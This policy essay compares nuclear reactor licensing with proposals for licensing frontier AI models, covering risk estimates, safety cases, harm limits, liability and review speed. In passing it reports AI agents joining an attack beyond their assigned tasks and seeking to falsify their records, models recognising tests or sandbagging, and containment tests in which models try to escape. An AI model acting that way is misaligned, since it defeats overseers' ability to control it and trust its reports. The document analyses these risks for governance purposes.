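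The method starts with a model's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can access. Assessors trace how each could lead to harm in society, then place the likelihood and severity in broad bands, typically a factor of ten wide. They also record the evidence and assumptions behind each judgement, so that a reviewer can challenge them one at a time.

The range of estimates for a route to harm widens quickly as the number of uncertain steps grows. Suppose a route has three steps, and assessors put the chance of the first between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the second between 1 in 10 and certain, and the third between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The chance of all three is then between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. An authority couldn't use this range to decide whether a model meets a safety goal of 1 in 100,000. It could still use the estimates to see that the first and third steps are the best places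 to add safeguards, or that this route matters less than one whose chance is at least 1 in 100.

Wisakanto and colleagues hope to produce absolute risk estimates that can guide decisions throughout a model's life. That seems achievable for ordinary errors, where test results can narrow the bands. But when a model recognises that it is being tested, the bands rest largely on the assessors' opinions, and readers of a report card could mistake those opinions for measurements.

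New reactors have a milder version of this difficulty. Joslin and colleagues say the classical method isn't adequate for new reactors because its data come from light-water plants. They recommend simulating the physics of how parts fail, but AI developers have no comparable theory of how a model comes to misbehave.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper to argue for using safety cases for the most capable models, both in developers' own rules and in government regulation.

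For the example model's training run, the main claim might be that the model won't affect any computer outside the developer's data centres. Three supporting claims could be that the model has no connection to the internet, that monitoring would detect a connection within 15 minutes, and that staff could then stop the run before it did harm. The developer would supply evidence for each. OpenAI's September incident would have disproved the claim about the connection but not the claim about monitoring. Setting out the argument this way helps a reviewer see which claims still hold after one fails.

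On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases in its guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. The guidelines cover training the model to behave as intended, containing it and monitoring it, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November it had introduced safety cases, and it required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

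In a safety case, a developer can argue that the model couldn't cause a disaster even if it tried, that its safeguards would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes these arguments, which need different evidence. Evaluation awareness weakens the argument about trust most, because good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The argument about inability also becomes doubtful if the model may be deliberately underperforming.

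People can also write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. An AI developer under pressure to release a model could easily make the same mistake. The authority should therefore pay independent reviewers to look for evidence against the developer's safety case, and give them access to the model.

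### Assuming the worst about the model

The remaining approach is to assume that the model wants to cause harm and ask whether the safeguards would stop it. This resembles a design basis threat in which the model is the attacker. The developer no longer has to prove that the model has good intentions, the claim that current tests support least well.

Joslin and colleagues propose a way to make worst-case analysis practical for new reactors. The analyst starts with strictly pessimistic assumptions and refines them only if the design can't pass. Parts with good data then get realistic failure rates, while some parts without data may still be treated as certain to fail. For an AI licence, the analyst would start by assuming that the model's training to behave well always fails. The developer could claim credit for network isolation, limits on access and human approval if it had tested them.

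OpenAI already does something like this during training. It says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment (training models to act as intended) to prevent harm, so it relies heavily on isolation. It has teams of its strongest models try to escape or reach agents they should be isolated from. If the models fail, OpenAI can claim that its containment held against attackers of that ability under those conditions. The claim doesn't extend to a more capable successor, and it is weaker if the models didn't try their hardest.

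The approach gets harder to use as a model becomes more useful. A customer may want an agent to read email, change software and spend money, and a hostile model with those permissions could do a lot of damage. OpenAI says it depends more on alignment and system-level controls as models gain broader access, so wide release relies more on the claim with the weakest evidence. Joslin and colleagues see a similar problem in reactor analysis. In a defensible worst case, every safety system and the emergency response fail together, and the resulting cost estimates are often too inflated to help anyone decide.

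Licensing can therefore still use failure analysis, but in a changed form. An authority can accept measured failure rates as evidence about ordinary errors, and it can accept tests against a specified attacker as evidence about misuse. It can license training and limited use on worst-case assumptions about the model. To license wide release with broad permissions, it would have to accept some claim about the model's intentions or restrict the permissions until it no longer needs such a claim.

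### Reactors have human error and sabotage too

A sceptic could reply that none of this is new, since nuclear plants depend on people who make mistakes and might betray their employer. Fault trees already include errors such as a worker leaving a valve closed, and the design basis threat includes an employee who helps the attackers. The NRC can't observe employees' intentions directly, but it requires background checks, drug and alcohol testing, limits on working hours and observation of employees' behaviour.

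The reply is right that an authority can license a plant without proof that everyone inside it is trustworthy. It also supports the worst-case approach, because a plant's protection depends partly on limiting what any one person can reach. But the NRC has decades of experience screening employees. Its June proposal would drop repeated credit checks on people with access to a plant, citing evidence that these checks add little to criminal-record updates and observation at work. Nobody has a comparable record of which checks reveal an untrustworthy model.

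An AI model may also find more accomplices than a saboteur at a nuclear plant, who has to recruit colleagues one by one and risks being refused or reported. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. A developer that uses one copy of a model to supervise another can't assume that the supervisor will object, so at least some checks have to come from people or from a system with different weaknesses.

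## Setting limits on harm without a measurable release

No set of checks can rule out every accident, so the NRC also limits the radiation dose that people outside a plant may receive in an accident. It can do this because radioactive material has to travel from the fuel to a person's body, and engineers can estimate how much gets through at each stage. The harm an AI model does depends much more on what other people do, and a licensing authority has no comparable quantity to limit.

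### From the core to a person's lungs

The calculation starts with the core's inventory, the amount of each radioactive substance in the fuel. The example reactor would hold about 3 × 10^18 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of iodine-131. Iodine-131 is a particular concern because it escapes easily from melting fuel and collects in the thyroid gland.

Engineers then estimate the source term, meaning the amount, kind and timing of the material that gets out. Suppose the fuel melts and gives off a third of its iodine. Water sprays and surfaces inside the containment building capture 99% of that, and 1% of the remainder leaks outside:

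3 × 10^18 × 1/3 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10^14 becquerels

The wind dilutes the release on its way to the site boundary. Engineers describe this with a dispersion factor, here 10^-4 seconds per cubic metre. Multiplying the release by this factor gives the concentration in the air, added up over the time the cloud takes to pass. A person at the boundary who breathes 3.5 × 10^-4 cubic metres of air a second would inhale 3.5 million becquerels. Each becquerel of inhaled iodine-131 gives a dose of about 8.9 × 10^-9 sieverts, so the whole calculation is:

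10^14 × 10^-4 × 3.5 × 10^-4 × 8.9 × 10^-9 ≈ 0.03 sievert

American regulators use an older unit, the rem, which is a hundredth of a sievert, so the dose is about 3 rem. This figure is a weighted average over the whole body, and the thyroid would receive about 100 rem. A full analysis would add other radioactive substances and the radiation from the cloud and the ground.

A reviewer who doubts one of these numbers can ask for evidence about that number alone. For example, the operator can pressurise the containment building and measure how much it leaks. Weather can change the dispersion factor tenfold or more, so applicants have to assume unfavourable weather.

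### What the NRC limits

The NRC's siting criterion is 25 rem. An applicant assumes that much of the core melts, then calculates the dose to somebody standing at the edge of the land the operator controls during the worst two hours. A separate calculation covers somebody farther away for as long as the cloud takes to pass. The example dose of 3 rem is about an eighth of the criterion. The NRC uses the 25 rem figure to judge whether a design and a site are good enough together. It doesn't regard 25 rem as an acceptable dose for the public, whose limit from a plant's normal operation is 0.1 rem a year.

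Small reactors may soon face a stricter test in return for simpler licensing under the NRC's proposed Part 57, a set of rules for microreactors and other reactors of similar risk. Comments on the proposal closed on 15 June 2026. According to the National Law Review, an applicant would have to show that an accident would give a dose of no more than 1 rem at the site boundary. The applicant could analyse either a deliberately pessimistic accident or a more realistic one that leaves out physically impossible assumptions.

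The example reactor would fail this test unless its owner cut the release by about two-thirds or moved the boundary outwards. Even then, it would fail a second condition, a limit of 10 metric tons of nuclear fuel, because a core of its size holds more than 80. The NRC asked for comments on whether to replace the fuel limit with a performance test. A reactor that qualified would need no emergency planning zone. If it also stayed within the dose limit without any action by its operators, they could work under a general licence instead of individual ones.

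In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals to address how often accidents happen, which dose limits don't control. A reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from other accidents, or to the risk of dying of cancer from other causes. That is about 5 in 10 million a year for sudden death within a mile of the plant and 2 in a million a year for fatal cancer within ten miles.

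NRC staff usually work with simpler benchmarks: core damage less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and a large early release less than once in 100,000. If all 94 American power reactors just met the core damage benchmark, the country could expect one such accident about every 106 years. The NRC uses the goals and benchmarks to guide its rules and decisions, but they are not legal limits.

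### Misuse has no fixed path

An analyst could try to estimate the harm from misuse of a model with a similar multiplication:

expected harm = attempts × added chance of success × damage

The number of attempts depends on who uses the model and what they want. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had stopped several potential efforts by scientists to use its Claude models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. But a company can count only the attempts it notices on its own service, and some of the people it blocks may have had innocent reasons.

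How much a model raises someone's chance of causing harm depends on the knowledge and equipment they already have. A model that explains a laboratory technique may make little difference to an expert who already knows it or to a beginner who has no laboratory. It could make a large difference to someone who has the equipment but is missing some of the knowledge. The damage then depends on other people's defences, such as how quickly doctors notice an outbreak or whether a hospital has updated its software.

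The table uses invented inputs for one kind of attack with the example model. It would be hard to prove any of them wrong.

| Case | Attempts a year | Added chance that each succeeds | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Middle | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| High | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

The high estimate is 100 million times the low one. An authority could refuse the example model a licence based on the high estimate or grant one based on the low estimate, and no measurement could settle which estimate is right.

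The word "added" causes a further problem. If three developers sell equally capable models, each can truthfully say that its model adds almost nothing, because a criminal could use one of the others. All three would pass even if together they made an attack much easier. An authority should therefore compare every model with a fixed baseline, such as what people can do with an ordinary internet search.

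### A trial of novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) uses roughly that baseline and provides the best evidence so far on the added chance of success. Between June and August 2025, the team randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or both the internet and language models. The participants attempted five tasks that together imitated the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The team registered its plan in advance, and the investigators didn't know who had used the models.

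The models did not help more people complete the central series of tasks. About 5.2% of the group with models completed it, compared with 6.6% of the group without. The models may have helped with individual tasks, since the group with models did better on four of the five. The most notable gap was in cell culture, where 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without, but this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

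Those percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other, too few to rule out a serious effect. A rough calculation from the counts gives a range for the true difference from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 points in favour of the models. A 6-point gain would nearly double the success rate. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

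If a longer project had five difficult steps and the same ratio applied to each, the models could cut the overall chance of success to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be (0.74^5) or raise it about 120-fold (2.62^5). The higher figure can't be right for the trial's tasks, where completion rates were similar, but it is harder to rule out for a more difficult, untested project.

The trial also provides little evidence about experts or determined criminals, and its models are now well over a year old. It appears to be the only randomised trial of its kind in a physical laboratory, so we don't have a comparable result for any 2026 model. An authority that wanted an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6% to 12% would need about 700 participants, more than four times as many as Hong's team recruited. If this larger trial took a summer, as Hong's did, the example developer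 would have updated its model before the results were available.

### Limiting capability

Most developers therefore set limits on what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies and lists capability thresholds first among their shared elements. A capability threshold is the point at which an ability would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses such thresholds, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

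A capability level is a little like a reactor's radioactive inventory, because it describes what could cause harm without predicting how much harm people will suffer. Unlike a reactor's inventory, though, a model's capability can increase when someone connects it to the internet. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability and says that what counts as frontier changes with a model's tools, permissions and operating environment. A licence would have to specify those conditions along with the capability, much as the 25-rem criterion applies to a particular reactor on a particular site.

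There are also still no agreed methods for evaluating the abilities that worry governments most, which include cyberattacks, help with weapons and escape from human control (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that the basic inputs to risk management were underdeveloped across the industry, that companies kept discretion over the most important decisions, and that they had sometimes weakened their commitments without a clear justification. An authority that adopted a company's own thresholds would have the same weaknesses in its rules.

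Capability tests are more convincing when they show that a model is harmless. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* describes an entry test for less advanced developers, in which a model must score below a threshold on every general test on a list. The thresholds would be set safely below the best scores of early 2024. Developers would have to give the model good tools and check that it hadn't failed for trivial reasons. The model would also have to score below separate thresholds on tests closer to the hazards, which helps catch a specialised biology model that is poor at mathematics.

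This works like the 1-rem test in Part 57. An authority can exempt a weak model without knowing exactly how much harm a strong one would do. But the test doesn't help the authority assess the example model, which would exceed every threshold.

### Limiting risk directly

A risk threshold limits the chance and the size of a harm together. For example, a law might allow no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that a model contributes to an attack killing 1,000 people. Such a limit is closer to what the public cares about than a test score. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) puts defining harms and acceptable risks first in its list of ten gaps.

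Nobody can yet show whether a model meets such a threshold. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, written for an imaginary developer, adds safety margins to its thresholds to allow for errors in measurement. This is sensible when an estimate may be wrong by a factor of two, but if it may be wrong by a factor of a million, a margin large enough to cover the error would rule out almost every model.

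Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed auditors would judge whether the largest developers' precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This standard avoids false precision, but two competent auditors could disagree about what is acceptable while both following the law. A legislature could still adopt a risk threshold that works like the NRC's safety goals. The licensing authority would use the threshold to decide how strict the capability tests should be, but no developer would have to prove that it met the threshold to get a licence.

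### The trigger in Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which it shared privately with members of Congress, sets the same limit as the FRONTIER Act: over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. According to Baker Botts, a judge could halt a model only at the Commerce Department's request, and only if the risk of such harm was foreseeable and near-term. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

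The dollar threshold is easy to understand, but it doesn't specify how likely the damage must be. Suppose one model has a 20% chance of causing $900 million in damage and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $2 billion. The first has an expected loss of $180 million and the second $20,000, yet only the second exceeds the threshold. A judge would have to rely on the words "foreseeable" and "near-term" to exclude the second model, and could do nothing about the first.

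A limit on harm also depends on which causes it covers. A 2025 Anthropic proposal defined catastrophic risk to include biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. According to Baker Botts, a model that helped somebody build a chemical weapon would not trigger the new draft's power unless a cyberattack or an escape was also involved.

California's administration has proposed an emergency shutdown rule that sets no damage threshold. Officials could halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The rule could cover threats its drafters didn't foresee, but developers would be less certain about when it applies.

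The draft bill and the reactor rules also place the burden of proof on opposite sides. A reactor applicant has to show that the dose will stay below 25 rem, whereas under Anthropic's draft the government has to show that the risk is above the threshold. The estimates in the table are so uncertain that whichever side has the burden of proof will usually lose. The draft's trigger could be useful in an emergency where the evidence is strong, but it would be a poor condition for granting a licence.

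### A hazard scale borrowed from nuclear facilities

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short policy proposal from November, calls for a common scale of AI hazards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels and the safeguards each requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. These bodies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. The proposal names no author or issuing organisation, so readers can't tell whose political or commercial interests it reflects.

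The proposal is modeled on two existing scales that work differently: the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The Energy Department initially sorts facilities other than reactors mainly by how much of each radioactive material they hold. Staff can weigh the material and compare it with a published list of amounts, which come from dose calculations like the one for iodine.

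Even those amounts depend on how the dose is calculated. An update to the dose models and assumptions raised the quantity of plutonium-239 that puts a building into the lowest nuclear category from 8.4 grams to 38.6 grams. The plutonium was just as dangerous as before, but officials could trace the change to particular inputs. AI agencies would have no material to weigh or dose calculation to update.

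Biosafety levels are a better precedent. Experts assign a laboratory one of four levels by considering how easily a microbe spreads, how severe the disease is, whether a treatment exists and what the staff will do with it, without having to predict the number of deaths. Agencies could classify AI models by similar judgements about a model's abilities, its tools and who can use it. This comparison also has a weakness, because a laboratory can usually look up a known microbe's record, while a new frontier model has none. Six months is probably enough to draft a first set of levels, but it leaves little time to test whether different teams would assign the same model to the same level.

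### Liability depends on tracing the cause

If an authority can't limit harm in advance, it could try to make developers pay for harm afterwards. American nuclear law does some of this through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to Reddy, the Act addressed the problem that a serious accident could cost more than an operator was worth, so the company saved no money by preventing damage beyond what would bankrupt it.

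The Act requires operators to buy the maximum private insurance available. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, every reactor owner has to contribute to a shared fund. Reddy argues that this gave operators a reason to watch one another and insurers a reason to send engineers into plants and recommend improvements. The contribution is roughly $160 million per reactor, so 94 reactors could supply about $15 billion. Five AI developers would have to pay $3 billion each to match that, and the money would still fall far short of the damage from an engineered pandemic. Reddy expects the government would have to cover losses on that scale.

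Insurers also need someone to establish what caused the loss. After a major nuclear accident, the Act can stop an operator from using certain legal defences, but injured people still have to prove that radiation harmed them. In 1996, ten people with test cases over Three Mile Island lost because they lacked adequate evidence of exposure, and an appeals court upheld that result. A court could reject their claims because experts can estimate radiation exposure from instruments, weather records and blood tests.

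It's much harder to tell whether an AI model caused a harm. In November 2026, Americans had trouble catching flights, sending emails and logging into bank accounts. Federal officials blamed separate technical failures, but lawmakers were sceptical and the public worried that AI was involved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). No instrument can settle whether AI was involved the way a radiation monitor could settle whether a reactor had leaked.

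California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and had misled the public. A state may find it easier to prove that a company lacked safeguards than that its model caused a particular injury. That is a reason to make safeguards a condition of the licence, so that failing to maintain them is an offence whether or not anyone can trace the harm.

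Investigators also have to decide whose act caused an AI incident. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published guidance that distinguishes between actions an AI agent was instructed to take and those it wasn't. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that if an outsider tricks an agent with a hidden command, the agent's action counts as instructed. If the agent exploits a human mistake on its own initiative, the action is uninstructed and can count as a "control incident". The distinction is useful to a court, but applying it requires reliable records of what the agent received and did. In July, OpenAI's agents looked for ways to falsify their records.

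Reddy suggests legal presumptions about causation and a requirement that developers keep enough information for investigators to reconstruct what happened. For example, a court could presume that a model contributed to an attack if the attacker had used it and the developer had deleted the logs. This would give developers a strong reason to keep records. It would be less help to somebody harmed by an open-weight model, because the person running the model controls the logs.

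### The disputed death toll of Chernobyl

Nuclear harm is harder to measure than the dose calculation may suggest. It is widely accepted that about 30 workers and firefighters died within a few months of the Chernobyl accident, but projections of the eventual deaths vary widely. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, projected up to 4,000 deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people. A team led by the International Agency for Research on Cancer projected about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065, with a range of 6,700 to 38,000. Greenpeace estimated about 93,000 deaths.

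Much of the disagreement concerns small doses to very large numbers of people. Suppose a million people each receive 0.01 sievert. If the risk of a fatal cancer rises in proportion to dose, at 5% per sievert, the radiation will cause about 500 cancer deaths, but if doses that small are harmless, it will cause none. An extra 500 deaths would be too few to detect among the roughly 200,000 people in that population who would die of cancer anyway.

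Human decisions also changed the toll. Soviet officials waited about a day and a half before evacuating the nearby town of Pripyat, and children in the region went on drinking milk contaminated with iodine-131, which caused many of the later thyroid cancers. Evacuation can also kill people. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, officials linked more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture, mostly of older people, to the evacuation and its aftermath.

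The harm from a reactor accident also depends on how others respond, and experts can disagree about it by a factor of 20. But the NRC doesn't have to settle the death toll before it grants a licence, because its siting criterion limits the dose. People who accept the Chernobyl Forum's estimate can still agree with people who accept Greenpeace's that a dose of 3 rem is below the 25 rem limit.

An AI authority needs a quantity that people can check even while they disagree about the final harm. The nearest candidate is a model's score on tests of dangerous abilities, taken with stated tools and access, so the licensing function of setting limits on harm survives only in altered form. For instance, the authority could refuse to let the public use the example model if it solved more than half of a set of hacking tasks, and both sides could verify the score. The authority would have to defend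 the choice of one half as a judgement, since nobody can calculate how many people a model that scores 50% would harm.

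## Deciding in time when new models appear every few months

An authority can enforce a capability limit only if it finishes testing a model before the developer replaces it. Reactor reviews can be slow because reactors last so long. An operating licence runs for 40 years, so an 18-month review takes less than 4% of the licence's length. For a model that is replaced after two months, a proportionate review would take about two days.

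### Three reactor reviews

The NRC's records give the dates for a large plant, a design certification and a recent construction permit.

| Project | Application | Staff safety evaluation | Permission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 and 4, licences to build and run | March 2008 | August 2011 | February 2012 | 46 months |
| NuScale, design certification | December 2016 | August 2020 | February 2023 | 74 months |
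| Kemmerer 1, construction permit | March 2024 | December 2025 | March 2026 | 24 months |

The Vogtle dates in the NRC's *Issued Combined Licenses and Limited Work Authorizations for Vogtle* leave out some of the NRC's review work, because the application relied on a site permit and a reactor design that the NRC reviewed separately. Construction still took far longer than the review. The NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant* dates the finding that let unit 3 load fuel to August 2022, ten and a half years after the licence. The same finding for unit 4 came in July 2023, according to the NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 4*. The review therefore took roughly a quarter of the time between the application and permission to load fuel.

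The review of NuScale's reactor shows how a product can change while a regulator is studying it. The NRC (2020) announced that its staff had finished their safety evaluation on the original 42-month schedule. The agency then had to turn the certification into a regulation and invite public comment, which took another two and a half years. In 2020 NuScale was already planning to use 60-megawatt modules instead of 50-megawatt ones, and the new version needed additional review.

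The certification also left three technical issues for later applicants to resolve, according to the NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023). One was whether the steam generators could withstand oscillations in water flow. NuScale first wrote that its design would prevent the oscillations, then that it would reduce them to acceptable limits, and finally that it would make them less likely. Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues report in *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) that NuScale spent more than $500 million on the application, and that changes such as redesigned emergency cooling valves forced the NRC to repeat parts of its review.

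The NRC reviewed TerraPower's Kemmerer plant in Wyoming much faster. The agency said its staff completed the technical review in less than 18 months (NRC, 2026). The whole process took two years, after years of preliminary work with the agency, and TerraPower still needs a separate licence to operate the plant. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* (2026) adds that the NRC finished five months ahead of its original timeline but three months after a shorter target it set in 2025.

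### Deadlines, hearings and AI tools

In Executive Order 14300, the White House (2025) told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to enforce its deadlines through fixed caps on the hourly fees it can recover from applicants. If a review runs late, the NRC loses income, but the applicant doesn't automatically get a licence.

The NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* lists six completed reviews, all faster than planned. This is weak evidence of efficiency because the agency set the schedules itself. The review of Kairos Power's Hermes 1 test reactor took 18 months, and the Hermes 2 review took only 10, partly because the NRC reused environmental information from the first. These two reviews suggest that a regulator can save time when a new application closely resembles one it has already examined.

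The 2026 hearing reforms let more of the licensing work happen at the same time. The law requires a hearing on every construction permit for a power reactor, even if nobody objects. A rule that took effect in May removed a list of environmental findings that the hearing had to produce. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) explains that the agency can now hold the hearing earlier, so the hearing no longer delays the licence. The rule doesn't change how staff review an application.

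Under the rule from November, contested hearings will also start earlier, soon after the NRC accepts an objection for hearing, without waiting for the staff to finish their review. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) gives limits of 18, 12 and 6 months, depending on complexity. According to the National Law Review, a combined licence that cites a certified design generally falls in the 12-month group. The NRC's general counsel predicted that hearings would finish no later than the staff's review, but the rule is too new to check this.

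The evidence that AI tools speed up reviews is also thin. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) attributes the claim to Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer. Three months earlier she had described the agency's adoption of AI as "small steps", according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). In its account of its six faster reviews, the NRC credits changes in procedure and mentions AI only in pilots and as help with tasks such as finding precedents and comparing documents.

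A March demonstration produced a more specific result, but for applicants. The Department of Energy (2026) said an AI tool had converted a safety analysis into a 208-page licensing document in one day, which normally takes a team four to six weeks. An expert then checked the document. The tool had some trouble telling a safety limit from a normal operating range, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing*. Confusing the two could let an operator run a plant too close to the point of damage.

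Dave and colleagues project that a 42-month review could take 15 months if the applicant's AI agents exchanged questions and answers directly with the regulator's, while people still made the important safety decisions. They based this estimate on past NRC documents and a pilot, and no reactor has gone through such a review. Companies with a financial interest are also promoting the technology. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) warns of conflicts of interest when AI laboratories invest in the nuclear companies that will power their data centres. An AI authority would have a more direct conflict if it used a developer's own tool to review that developer's model.

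### Nine versions late

Epoch AI found that the lead among AI models changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader kept its place for about seven weeks. These changes involve several companies, but a single company can release new models just as quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

Suppose the example developer submits a finished model for an 18-month review and keeps producing a new version every two months. By the time the decision arrives, the developer will have nine newer versions. If each of them also has to wait 18 months, the public will always use a model nine versions behind the latest, or the developer will stop applying.

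The gap in ability could be large. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Estimates published in 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. Over 18 months that gives:

2^(18/4) ≈ 23

If the submitted model could handle ten-hour tasks, the frontier would have reached tasks of about 226 hours, or nearly six working weeks. This growth depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave doubling times of 89 days since 2024 and 196 days for the whole series since 2019, which imply growth of about 71-fold and 7-fold. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so it can't yet confirm that the trend is continuing.

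At the four-month rate, the frontier would grow by about 19% during a one-month review, so the authority would still be deciding on nearly current technology.

### Reviewing the model during training

The authority could do most of its work before the model is finished. The example model trains for 145 days, and reviewers could use the hold points to examine its security, test plans and early versions. They would then need perhaps two or three weeks with the final model. The NRC's new hearing schedule similarly runs two processes side by side.

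Reviewers would still be studying something that changes during the review, as the NRC's staff were with NuScale. A model may gain important abilities in its last weeks of fine-tuning, after most of the review is over. The authority would miss those abilities unless it repeated some of its work, but repeating all of it would lose the time that the parallel review saved. Most of the developer's updates also come from short periods of further training, which leave much less time for a parallel review.

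### Short deadlines and what happens when they pass

A law could give the authority 30 days to decide, but it would also have to specify what happens if the authority misses that deadline. Under American merger law, companies planning a large merger usually have to notify the government and wait 30 days, and may then proceed unless officials have asked for more information or gone to court.

Approval by default is risky when reviewers are scarce. Suppose five developers each submit six versions a year, and each review occupies six people for a month. The authority needs 15 reviewers to handle the 30 applications. If three of them leave, it can finish only 24 reviews a year, and six models will reach the public unreviewed. If all five developers apply in the same month, the authority needs 30 reviewers at once. A developer could also time a risky application for a busy month.

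The NRC's recent experience suggests that staff shortages are likely. FedScoop reports unusually high attrition at the agency and a White House proposal to cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. One commissioner, Bradley Crowell, told Congress that the most experienced people had left and that interns and fellows would replace them. Hiring is also slow. Dave and colleagues put the NRC's average time to hire at 148 days in the 2023 fiscal year, long enough for the example developer to release two more versions.

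If a missed deadline means automatic refusal, an understaffed authority will block safe models along with dangerous ones, and its staff will be under pressure to approve applications they haven't properly read. The fee caps in the executive order avoid both automatic approval and automatic refusal, but they take money from the regulator when it most needs to hire. Under any of these rules, the 30 days should start only when the application is complete, so that a developer can't use them up by sending documents late.

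### Approving the process or limiting access

The authority could instead approve the way a developer tests, secures and releases its models. The developer could then release each version without waiting, as long as it followed the approved process. This is the fastest option and would work well for routine updates, but it is weakest when a new model has abilities that the approved tests weren't designed to find.

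Another danger is that a regulator that delegates its checks may not fully understand what it approves. The Federal Aviation Administration lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, investigators found that the agency had not fully understood a flight-control system involved in both crashes. An AI authority that relied on developers' tests would need to repeat some of them itself, without telling the developer which ones.

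Provisional approval would let a developer serve a limited group of customers while the review continues. Suppose 1,000 vetted customers each make 100 requests a day for 60 days, and none of the 6 million requests leads to serious harm. An analyst could be 95% confident that the rate of serious harm is below about 1 in 2 million. If the model later handles 100 million requests a day, there could still be up to about 50 serious cases a day. The trial would also provide little evidence about misuse, because vetted customers are less likely than the public to include criminals.

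Limited access can also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Once customers have built products on the model, withdrawing it becomes expensive for them, even though they did nothing wrong. An expiry date on the provisional approval would help. Provisional approval with limited access isn't an option for an open-weight release.

### Full review only after a large step

Most new versions are modest improvements, so the authority could give each one a quick set of tests and reserve the full review for large gains in capability. If it required a full review each time the time horizon doubled, the example developer would need one every four months, or for every second version. The five developers would then need 15 full reviews a year instead of 30. Even if each quick set of tests took one person two weeks, the authority would need about nine reviewers instead of 15.

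The authority has to choose carefully which earlier version to compare each new version with. Suppose it requires a full review after a gain of 20 points on a hacking test, and each version gains 8. If it compares each version with the one before, it will never order a full review, even though the score will have risen by 72 points after nine versions. If it compares each version with the last one it fully reviewed, it will order a full review of every third version.

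A quick test can also miss a dangerous change that doesn't raise the score. For example, a new version may be no better at hacking but much less likely to refuse to help a criminal. The quick tests therefore need to cover the model's refusals and behaviour as an agent as well as its abilities. How much a developer may change between full reviews is a separate problem of change control.

### Intervention without a schedule in 2026

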